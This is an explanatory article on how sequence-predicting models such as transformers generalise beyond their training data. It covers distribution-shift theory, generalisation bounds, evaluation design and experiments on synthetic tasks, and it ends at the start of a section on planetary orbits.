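# How well sequence-predicting AI models generalise beyond their training data

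## What counts as outside the training data

A sequence-predicting model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an AI weather model they are states of the atmosphere a few hours apart. Most language models, and many forecasting models, use a network design called the transformer. People use sequence-predicting models every day on material unlike their training examples, and how well the models work on such material is the problem of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. An input or task is OOD for a model if it is absent from the model's training data or very rare in it.

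Whether something counts as outside the training data usually has no simple yes-or-no answer. A sentence can be ordinary even if its exact wording never appeared in the training data. Almost nobody can search the text used to train the largest language models. People can also disagree about whether a test result involved anything new because they define "new" differently.

### Next-token prediction and its uses

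In next-token prediction, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text. To generate text with the trained model, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Weather models are trained in the same way on numbers instead of words, usually with the squared difference between the forecast and the actual weather as the penalty.

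*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that after training, the parameters stay frozen while the model generates text. Changing them takes more training, which developers call fine-tuning when they use a smaller, more specific dataset. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They were interested in leaving the parameters unchanged and putting the task into the prompt. In few-shot use the prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, while in zero-shot use it contains only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

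"Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no examples of the task, but the training data may still hold thousands. Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use such terms without settling whether a model learns a new task when prompted or recognises one from training.

### What a held-out score covers

The standard check on a trained model is to set aside some of the data at random beforehand and measure the error on that part. Low error on this held-out data is good evidence that the model has done more than memorise. It is evidence about one source only, though. Call the training distribution P, meaning the range of examples in training and how often each kind occurs, and call the distribution in actual use Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

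error on Q = error on P + the price of moving from P to Q.

Held-out data measure the error on P. They contain nothing about the price of moving, which could be zero or ruinous.

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a perspective article in PLOS Biology, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) give an example from ecology. A network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap photographs from 18 American studies identified the animal correctly in about 97% of photographs from those studies. On other datasets from the same region, its accuracy fell to as low as 36%. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray object that biologists treat benchmark scores as reliable predictions of performance in the field. A score can predict this only if the test images vary in the same way as images from the field, and no test set covers animals at every distance, from every angle and against every background.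 They conclude that the only true evaluation for a given use is a test on data from that use.

### Support, density shift and support shift

The support of a distribution is the set of all cases that have some chance of appearing in it. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use it to separate two kinds of distribution shift. In a density shift, the test cases come from the same support as the training cases but with different frequencies. In a support shift, the test cases had no chance of appearing in training.

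*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes both density shifts and support shifts. Its satellite images cover the same regions of the world in training and testing, but some regions are scarce in training, and the main score is for the worst region. That part of the task is a density shift. Its tumour detector is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, which is a support shift with respect to hospitals.

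In theory, weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, corrects for a density shift. The weighted average error on the training data then equals the average error in use, provided that the right answers have not changed. For example, if a region makes up 1% of the training images and 20% of the images in use, its images get a weight of 20. The ratio is undefined where p(x) is zero, so the method requires p(x) to be above zero for every input that occurs in use. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) states this requirement as an assumption called overlap, meaning that any text that could appear in the target could also have appeared in the source. Tiny values of p(x) are nearly as bad, because a few heavily weighted examples then dominate the estimate and make it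 mostly noise. It therefore makes sense for "OOD" to cover very rare inputs as well as absent ones.

Zhao gives a short proof that the data alone guarantee nothing under a support shift. Let A be a set of cases that never occur in training. Suppose two worlds agree on everything outside A but have opposite yes-or-no answers for every case in A. The training data are identical in both worlds, so a learner produces the same model in both, and that model is wrong on each case in A in one of the two worlds. Collecting a thousand times more data from outside A would not help.

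Whether a case lies in the support depends on how one describes it. Voigt and colleagues placed small computer programs on two maps, one by the structure of the code and one by the curve that the program computes. A program can be far from the training examples on one map and close to them on the other. Similarly, a long sentence is almost always new as a string, but its grammar and subject may be common. So a claim that something is outside the training data is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect. Lin and colleagues point out that a shift can also involve facts that the text never records, such as who wrote it, or details in the text that the model's internal representation omits. A check that compares internal representations will miss both kinds of shift.

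### The Ben-David bound

Models do often transfer, so there ought to be something useful to say between "no guarantee" and "it usually works". The classic attempt is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their running example is a spam filter that learned from the email of current users (the source, s) and now has to serve a new user (the target, t), whose mail is a different mix. For any classifier h that answers yes or no, they proved that

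εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

A model's error rate on the target distribution is at most the sum of its error rate on the source distribution, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, and the combined error of the best single model for both.

Any two filters in the family under consideration disagree with each other on some fraction of the old users' mail and some fraction of the new user's. The measure d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions for any pair in the family. A difference between the mailboxes therefore counts only if it changes how often some pair of filters disagrees. One can estimate d without labelling any mail by training a classifier to tell the two mailboxes apart; the better it does, the larger d is.

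λ is the smallest value of εₛ + εₜ that any one filter can reach, and there is no such trick for finding it, because that takes labels from both sides. If the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, no filter suits them all, and λ is large however similar the mailboxes look. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), crediting work from 2019, makes the same point in general form, that a change in the labelling rule itself is hidden in λ.

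The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let h* be the best joint filter. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d, and their disagreement on the source is at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*). The errors of h* on the source and target add up to λ, so the error of h on the target is at most εₛ(h) + ½ d + λ.

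If the source error is 2%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%, but it may well be only 2%. For large networks the bound is often useless. If source and target do not overlap, and the family is rich enough to contain two classifiers that agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, then ½ d equals 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, as in the two-worlds argument. The bound is mainly useful as a checklist for when a model fails somewhere new: either it already did badly on the source, or the inputs differ in a way that matters to models of its kind, or the rule has changed.

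### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

If the training data do not determine a model's predictions outside their support, the learning method determines them. A method's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some kinds of rule over others when several fit the data.

The usual argument that every learner needs assumptions beyond its training data is the no-free-lunch theorem, from Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). For example, an unknown rule might label each of the eight three-bit strings yes or no, with training revealing five of the labels. The three remaining labels can be combined in 2³ = 8 ways. If all eight combinations are equally likely, any guess about one of the remaining strings is right in exactly four of them, so every learner averages 50% on the strings it has not seen. The theorem also implies that cross-validation,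 the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-out data, does no better on average than what Wolpert calls "anti-cross-validation", choosing the method that does worst.

The no free lunch theorem assumes that all possible labellings of the data are equally likely. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that labels drawn this way are noise and that real data are very different, so the theorem does not prove, as some people think, that machines cannot generalise. They measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. At most one bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself, whereas real datasets can be compressed heavily. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Image-recognition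 networks made provably useful predictions on tables of advertising clicks and airline delays that the researchers had rearranged into pictures. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained language models with random parameters had the same bias.

Networks generalise because their bias partly matches the world's regularities, but a simple rule can still be the wrong one. Zhao gives a toy case with two features, one that always determines the right answer and one that agrees with it, say, 99% of the time in training. A model that relies on the second feature will have an error of 1% on held-out data, but on data where the two agree only 10% of the time, its error will be 90%. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training data without following the true rule. For example, if every camel in the training photographs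 stands in a desert, a network can identify camels by detecting sand.

### A worked example with a parabola

Inductive bias is easy to see when a network fits a single curve. A ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units can only compute functions made of straight pieces. If it is trained on many points from y = x² with x between -1 and 1, it will fit that part of the parabola almost perfectly with short straight segments.

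There are no data to the right of x = 1, so an idealised network adds no bends there and simply continues its last segment. The parabola has slope 2 at x = 1, and the line with that slope through (1, 1) is 2x - 1. The network therefore gives 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. A held-out test on [-1, 1] would show almost no error, and more data from [-1, 1] would only improve the fit within that interval, where it is already good.

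Real networks behave almost this way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin, assuming infinite width and an idealised form of training. They then trained ordinary networks in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings and fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99. In practice the slope depends on the training points, so it need not be exactly 2 as in the idealised case.

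What I would not want a reader to conclude from this is that networks always fail out there.

The same bias towards straight lines helps when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues showed that a ReLU network then converges to the right function everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. They also replaced the ReLU units with units that square their input. Two-layer networks with these units extended parabolas well, but four-layer networks did not, because stacking the squaring units produces higher powers. The theorem does not cover transformers, so it gives no reason to expect a language model to extrapolate in a straight line.

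### Why the convex hull is a poor boundary

With one variable, a point is outside the training data if it is below the smallest training value or above the largest. The natural extension to many variables is to check whether the point is outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. A model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

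*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the hull of the training data is a poor boundary for what counts as outside it, because in high dimensions new points usually fall outside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the existing points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d existing points. At d = 100 that is about 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. The problem remains when a trained image network first converts the images into internal features. Using 30 of the network's 512 features, picked at random, 14% of test images fell inside the hull for MNIST (handwritten digits), about 1% for ImageNet (photographs) and none for CIFAR (small colour pictures).

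These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, and networks do very well on such images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the boundary, so even a fresh draw from the same distribution usually lands outside the hull. The definition also wrongly counts some unnatural images as within the training data. An equal blend of a training photograph of a cat and one of a lorry is inside the hull by construction, though no camera would have taken it. By this standard, the claim that neural networks only interpolate is false, but saying that they extrapolate is true only in a trivial sense.

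### Ways to build an OOD test

A more basic obstacle with large language models is that outsiders rarely know what the training data contain. The data may include test items or near copies of them, a problem called contamination. Brown and colleagues searched for overlaps between GPT-3's training text and its benchmarks, found little effect on most scores, and marked or withheld the few that looked inflated. Voigt and colleagues cite later work that found severe overlap in two popular programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. Some researchers avoid large models for this reason. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, so that a typo would be new to it.

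There are five common ways to build a test.

| Design | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Baseline and control for amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate all the data from known rules | Exactly which cases lie outside the support, and in what respect | That large models behave the same way on natural data | New cases from inside the support, equally hard; training sets of equal size |
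| Remove cases and retrain | That the missing cases cause the drop | Anything about models too costly to retrain; close relatives of the removed cases may remain | The same network with full data, and again with as many ordinary cases removed |
| Use material that is scarce in public | How performance varies with exposure | That exposure was zero, since public counts only approximate a private training set | The same tasks in common material; where retraining is possible, common material cut to the same amount |
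| Use events later than the training data | That the model did not copy the recorded outcome | That the events are unusual, since most new events resemble old ones | Comparable earlier events kept out of training; a count of similar cases in the training period |
| Write new tasks | That these exact items are not in the data, if they stay private | That the ideas behind them are new | Familiar tasks of matched difficulty; equal numbers of worked examples and practice tasks |

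Researchers can remove some cases from the training data, for example the strongest hurricanes, and retrain the model without them. They can also test the model on material that is scarce, such as rare programming languages, using counts of public code to estimate how scarce it is. Language models are often tested on events later than their training data, because these tests are easy to run and the model can't simply repeat answers it saw in training. But as Voigt and colleagues object, nobody can measure how far a new problem is from the old ones without access to the training data.

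The choice of baseline matters because a model may score lower on new cases if they are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a detector trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on North American fields, where the wheat may grow more densely and be harder for any detector to pick out. Comparing its American and European scores would mix the effect of the shift with the effect of harder images. They therefore kept the American test images fixed and trained a second detector on a mixture of both sources. It reached 63.3% accuracy and the Europe-only detector reached 49.6%, and the gap of 13.7 points is a fair estimate of how much the shift lowered accuracy. The fall from 97% to 36% in the camera-trap study is hard to interpret because the other datasets may contain more difficult photographs, and O'Shea-Wheller and Murray give no score for a network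 trained on them.

Experiments also need to control for the amount of data, for a similar reason. Removing a tenth of a model's training set may make it worse, whichever tenth is removed. In their mixed training sets, Koh and colleagues typically swapped examples in and out to keep the total about the same. A removal experiment can instead compare the model with a second one, trained after removing the same number of ordinary cases at random.

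Even a well-controlled performance gap shows the effect of only one shift. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because performance dropped on them, and they list others with real shifts but no appreciable drop, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews by new users.

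## Small transformers trained on fully known data

When researchers generate all of a model's training data themselves, they can measure how far a new case is from the nearest training example. Most of the networks in these experiments are far smaller than commercial language models, and the data are formulas, letter strings or simple calculations.

### Writing programs to match a curve

Voigt and colleagues built their test from arithmetic programs in one variable. A program starts from the input x and applies up to six operators, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The language has no built-in constants, but a program can construct some of them from x, such as 0 as x - x and 1 as exp(x - x). They listed every such program, dropped those without enough valid outputs, and kept about 7 million.

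The network receives 1,000 input-output pairs from a program, with inputs between -10 and 10, and has to write a program that gives the same outputs. An answer counts as correct if it gives the right output on all 1,000 inputs, even if its code differs from the original. The main score, pass@1, is the share of problems the network solves in a single attempt. Each training set contains a million programs, and each test set contains a thousand others.

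Voigt and colleagues used two measures of distance to place the programs on their two maps. To compare the behaviour of two programs, they ran both on a fixed grid of inputs and rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered. They then compressed each curve to 32 numbers and took the straight-line distance between the two lists. To compare syntax, they drew each program as a tree, with operators at the branching points and x at the tips, and compared which small fragments the trees contained.

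Take the program x + x. The program log(exp(x) × exp(x)) computes the same function, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the two are neighbours in behaviour. But their trees have nothing in common except the x at the tips. The programs x + x and x × x, on the other hand, differ in a single symbol, and one gives a straight line and the other a parabola. (Voigt and colleagues' own example of an equivalent pair, x and √(x × x), only works when x isn't negative.)

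In the density experiment, Voigt and colleagues compared three training sets. One was spread evenly over behaviours and another evenly over syntax. The third, the "diverse" set, was spread evenly over the distinct functions that the programs compute, and included different ways of writing the same function. The table gives pass@1 for each combination of training and test set.

| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Syntax test |
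|---|---|---|---|
| Even over behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Even over syntax | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The network trained evenly over behaviour scored highest on the mix it was trained on, but lost two thirds of that score when the mix changed. The network trained on the diverse set scored about 19% on every mix. Diverse sampling therefore raised the out-of-distribution score from about 10% to about 19%, but lowered the peak score. All three training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

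For the support experiment, Voigt and colleagues drew a boundary around the central 80% of programs on each map. They trained the network only on programs inside the boundary and tested it on new programs from both sides. On the behaviour map, the network solved 13.1% of problems on both sides. On the syntax map, it solved 18.8% inside the boundary and 13.0% outside, a relative drop of just over 30%. Allowing ten attempts per problem raised both scores, but the relative drop was still 27%.

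So the network coped with new kinds of curve as long as familiar code could produce them, but did worse when the target program had an unfamiliar structure. That second effect may be smaller or larger than it appears. There was no comparison network trained on the outer programs too, so some of the drop may come from those programs being harder, though not simply from their length, which had little effect on the success rate. But the scoring accepts any equivalent program, so a network could solve a problem with an unfamiliar target by writing familiar code for the same function. In that case, 30% understates how hard it is to write new structures.

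In a stricter run, Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest program for each function, so each function appeared in the data in only one version. The relative drop on new syntax grew to 56%, and the best score in the density experiment fell from about 30% to about 2%. They conclude that the alternative versions had been a "crutch" for the network. That may well be right, but the new training sets were also ten times smaller, and the 56% drop is from solving roughly four problems in a thousand to solving roughly two.

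Larger networks did better in every condition, and the gains were log-linear, meaning that multiplying the computing power by a given factor always added about the same number of percentage points. If ten times the compute takes a network from 10% to 15%, for example, another tenfold increase would take it to about 20%. The gap between familiar and new syntax widened with scale. However, these networks had between two and eight layers, and the longest training run took a day on one graphics card, so extending the trend to commercial models would be guesswork.

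Voigt and colleagues also checked which problems the networks solved when the test distribution differed from the training distribution. On average, the solved problems were closer to the training programs than the failed ones. Most failures were near misses, valid programs whose curves were almost right. The researchers describe this as fuzzy retrieval, in which the network blends programs it has seen instead of composing a new one from first principles. I don't think the distances alone establish this, because a system that did compose programs might also do better on problems that resembled its training data.

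### Step-by-step reasoning on four-letter strings

Voigt and colleagues' networks had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Modern language models usually write out such steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought. This might help with unfamiliar problems, since each step can be familiar even if the whole problem is new. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial language of letter strings.

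Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch only on examples built from two basic operations on strings of letters, F1 and F2, then tested them with a different task, length or format. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A typical training example gives a string and two operations, then the intermediate result, then the answer. For APPL with F1 followed by F2, the intermediate result is NCCY and the answer is CCYN.

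The networks got 100% of the examples right on pairs of operations seen in training. Two operations can form four ordered pairs, and when training covered three of them, accuracy on the fourth was 0.01%. Accuracy was 0% when the test pair included an operation absent from training.

The written steps show what went wrong. One network, trained only on F1 followed by F2, received the string HUSP with the instruction to apply F1 twice. It wrote UHFC, which is the correct first step. Then it applied F2, as in training, and answered HFCU. (The correct answer is HUSP, because moving 13 places twice brings each letter back to where it began.)

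Networks trained on F1 followed by F2 gave the right final answer to every problem that asked for F2 followed by F1, but got the intermediate step wrong every time. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a network can ignore the requested order and still be right. Zhao and colleagues then added a third operation, which reverses the string. Shifting and then reversing gives a different result from reversing and then shifting, and accuracy on the swapped order was 0%.

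The networks generalised just as badly to new lengths. Those trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one of them produced a four-letter answer. Networks trained on problems with a fixed number of steps also failed when that number changed. Changing the format hurt performance too, and inserting a meaningless token into the problem generally hurt it more than deleting or replacing a token.

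Yet fine-tuning easily repaired these failures. A very small share of examples of the new kind, about 0.015%, was enough for a network to learn an unseen combination quickly. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the training distribution without giving the model any general ability to reason. The result could also mean that the network already had most of what it needed, but that nothing in its training had required it to treat the second operation as variable.

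They support their account with a theorem that limits the loss on new data to the training loss, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the distributions of the training data and new data differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. For combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem can't explain why these networks failed. The Ben-David bound has the same weakness.

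### From tiny networks to large language models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Goedecke argued that it provides little evidence about real reasoning models. The network had about 600,000 parameters, and Goedecke doubts that models anywhere near that size can reason at all. The task is also a fixed computation, applying F1 and then F2, whereas reasoning models often abandon an approach that isn't working and go back. Goedecke also objects that the study calls the models' reasoning a mirage without comparing it with that of people, who also do badly outside the fields they know.

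Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection about size in the revised version of the study. They found the same pattern in networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing language models on the string problems, LLaMA3-8B (about 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-14B (about 14 billion). Both scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations, but on new combinations of familiar operations LLaMA3 scored 8.5% and Qwen3 scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.3% on three-step problems.

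So small size can't be the whole explanation. But the one-step result is odd, because a model has to apply one operation before it can apply two in a row. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format. That much training can easily tie the model to the format as well as teach it the operations. The experiment is good evidence about what narrow fine-tuning does to a large model. A better test of ordinary use would be to explain the two operations in English and ask an unmodified model to combine them.

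The role of the training data probably does carry over to large language models. In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues' networks saw at most three pairs of operations, always on strings of one length and in one format. A fixed template fits such data as well as the true rule does. The text used to train a large language model is far more varied, so the question is whether variety makes a network learn the rule.

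### When a network learns the rule

Earlier work mostly tested whether networks trained on short problems could solve longer ones. On algorithmic tasks, they usually could not. Voigt and colleagues cite *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), in which Hattie Zhou and others propose that a transformer generalises to longer inputs only if the general procedure is simpler for it to represent than a shortcut tied to particular positions.

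*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a preference for simplicity can make a learner generalise wrongly. Suppose the rule is to accept a string if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data are all strings of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A learner that memorised those two strings would be right on every training case but would wrongly reject 000111. With so little data, the list may be shorter to write down than the rule, in which case a learner that prefers the shortest description would choose the list.

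Chain-of-thought gives a network many more opportunities to learn such shortcuts. In the expression add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit of each result kept, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 6 (the last digit of 16) and adding 1 gives 7. A standard chain-of-thought model writes the whole calculation as one text and can use everything written so far to predict each new token. A recursive language model opens a separate context for each subtask and passes only the answer back, so its context contains only double(2) while it works on that step.

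Yang and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer both ways, on the same expressions. Given enough examples, both versions were nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind. The team then trained both versions only on calculations whose full text was shorter than 595 tokens, and tested them on longer ones.

| Length of the calculation, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Standard chain-of-thought |
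|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The standard model does about as well as picking one of the ten digits at random. The recursive model stays accurate because a long calculation consists mostly of short subtasks like those in training. It becomes less accurate on the longest calculations, where some subtasks are longer than any it was trained on.

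To test whether shortcuts were responsible, Yang and colleagues deliberately added some to the training data. In one training set, a value that appeared deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, so a model with access to the whole text could copy it. In the test set, the two no longer matched. The standard model got 7.0% of these problems right and gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced its answer, got 87.3% right. The standard model had learned the wrong rule and applied it quite consistently, following the shortcut between 70% and 99% of the time across six such constructions.

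They also prove that a shortcut of this kind must cause at least one error. Suppose a model reads whole calculations, fits all the training data, and uses a rule with a shorter description than any rule that fits the same data by reading only the current subtask. Then the model handles at least one subtask in the training data correctly in its original surroundings but incorrectly on its own. If the model instead gave the same response to every subtask with and without its surroundings, its rule would also fit the data by reading the subtask alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule has a longer description.

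Isolation guarantees correct behaviour only on subtasks that the model has already learned. It also requires the designer to mark where each subtask begins and ends in the training data, and to be right that nothing outside the subtask matters. If a step depended on earlier text that was hidden, the problem would be unsolvable.

More varied data can produce the general rule without hiding anything. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small (roughly 90 million parameters) on a pattern-completion task. Each prompt shows an example with the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two items of a new sequence. After "cat dog dog", "sun map" should continue with "map", and after "cat dog cat", it should continue with "sun". The actual prompts used arbitrary labels instead of words.

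Li and Webb intervened on the network's internal activity, because a right answer alone doesn't show how the network found it. They averaged the activity at the third token over many ABA prompts and, separately, over many ABB prompts. On a new prompt, they subtracted one average from the activity and added the other. If the network represents the pattern separately from the particular tokens, this should switch its answer to the one the other pattern requires. They call the share of prompts where the answer switches this way the flip rate.

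When each network first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 tokens, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, the flip rate also rose from 5% to 95% when the number of patterns increased from two to ten. The ten patterns were also longer (five tokens instead of three), so the rise can't be attributed to the number of patterns alone.

Li and Webb also built a shortcut into some training sets by having half the tokens appear only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network could then identify the pattern from the group the third token belonged to, without comparing tokens. The networks were tested on ordinary prompts and on prompts where the two groups swapped roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 did well on the ordinary prompts but failed on the swapped ones. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed both tests, even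 though the shortcut had worked on every training example.

Yang and colleagues' argument about short descriptions suggests a reason. The shortcut needs a list of which group each token belongs to, and that list has 100 entries for a vocabulary of 100 and 10,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000. The rule "see which earlier token the third one repeats" is the same length in both cases, so above some vocabulary size it is shorter than the shortcut.

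The amount of training also mattered. With only 50 tokens, the network first solved the task using statistics about individual tokens. Its flip rate rose only after it had trained for about 6.5 times as many steps as it needed to become accurate. A much smaller network, with about half a million parameters, skipped that phase and had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it was accurate. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. So a larger network can be more prone to a shortcut, at least for a while.

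The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. Li and Webb removed attention, the component through which a transformer compares tokens, and trained a plain network on a vocabulary of 10,000. It also reached a flip rate of 100%, but took about twice as long to learn the task. It is uncertain how far this extends to large language models, because the small networks developed only some of the mechanisms that earlier research had found in large ones, and large models learn from many kinds of data at once.

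Zhao and colleagues' string experiments belong at the low-variety end of this scale. They used two or three operations and one string length, and Li and Webb's results suggest that a model trained on such data would learn a template rather than the general rule. Whether fifty operations and a range of lengths would have produced the general rule is an open question, but testing it would take little compute.

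### Combining known skills under reinforcement learning

All the networks described so far learned by predicting examples. Developers now often add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model might learn more general procedures this way, because training rewards any correct answer, however the model reached it.

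*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single skills with training on combinations of them. The tasks involve simple data structures such as lists. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters. Training used problems of length 5 to 10, and the tests used lengths up to 30.

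Reinforcement learning on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences of them, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on tasks that require the model to complete several branches of work and then merge the results. On these tasks, models trained on the separate pieces stayed close to perfect on the pieces, but their accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero.

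Compounding errors explain part of this. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time will complete 30 in a row only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). He et al. add that a long sequence leads to intermediate states that single-operation training may never include. They also tested supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict worked solutions. Its accuracy was high at the training lengths but fell sharply on longer problems, where reinforcement learning did better.

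*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar advantage when training depth is fixed. The models trained only on three functions applied in a row and were tested on two to eight. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 40.3% on average over supervised fine-tuning alone, and by much more on combinations absent from training. It also improved performance on single functions, which the models had never practised separately. The training method may therefore partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed one step above or below their training depth.

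*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) distinguishes between solving longer problems and combining steps in new ways. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 36, one solution is (5 + 7) × 3. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, like Voigt and colleagues' programs. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and also produced tree shapes that were new to them. They remained weak on trees with most of the calculation on the right-hand side, perhaps because a model that writes from left to right has to write the start of such an expression before it has worked out the rest.

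Models do less well when they must combine skills they practised separately. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, leaving out every problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the individual skills, but in almost all cases this did not carry over to problems that combined them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

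Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has never seen them combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of problems in modular arithmetic and related number systems. All the models had first learned the individual problem types by supervised fine-tuning, and some had also seen chains of two. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems then helped only the models that had seen chains of two, although the others could also solve every individual problem type. *Select and Improve* notes that this result is in tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan and others, which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. According to He and colleagues, that study used nested functions that transform strings.

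The two findings may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, though that behaviour can be rare. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, about 15% of batches of 16 attempts will contain a success to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model may have started with some ability to compose functions, because a general language model was probably trained on plenty of computer code containing nested functions.

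He and colleagues know every example in their reinforcement learning stage, but they did not control the text used to train the model they started from. A sequence of 30 list operations is longer than any in the reinforcement learning stage, but the original text may have contained similar sequences, which is the uncertainty that fully known data were supposed to remove.

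## Planetary orbits and whether a predictor learns Newton's law

Simulated orbits are another kind of data whose underlying rules are fully known. A program computes every path from Newton's laws, so researchers can test whether a network trained only to predict the next position has learned those laws.

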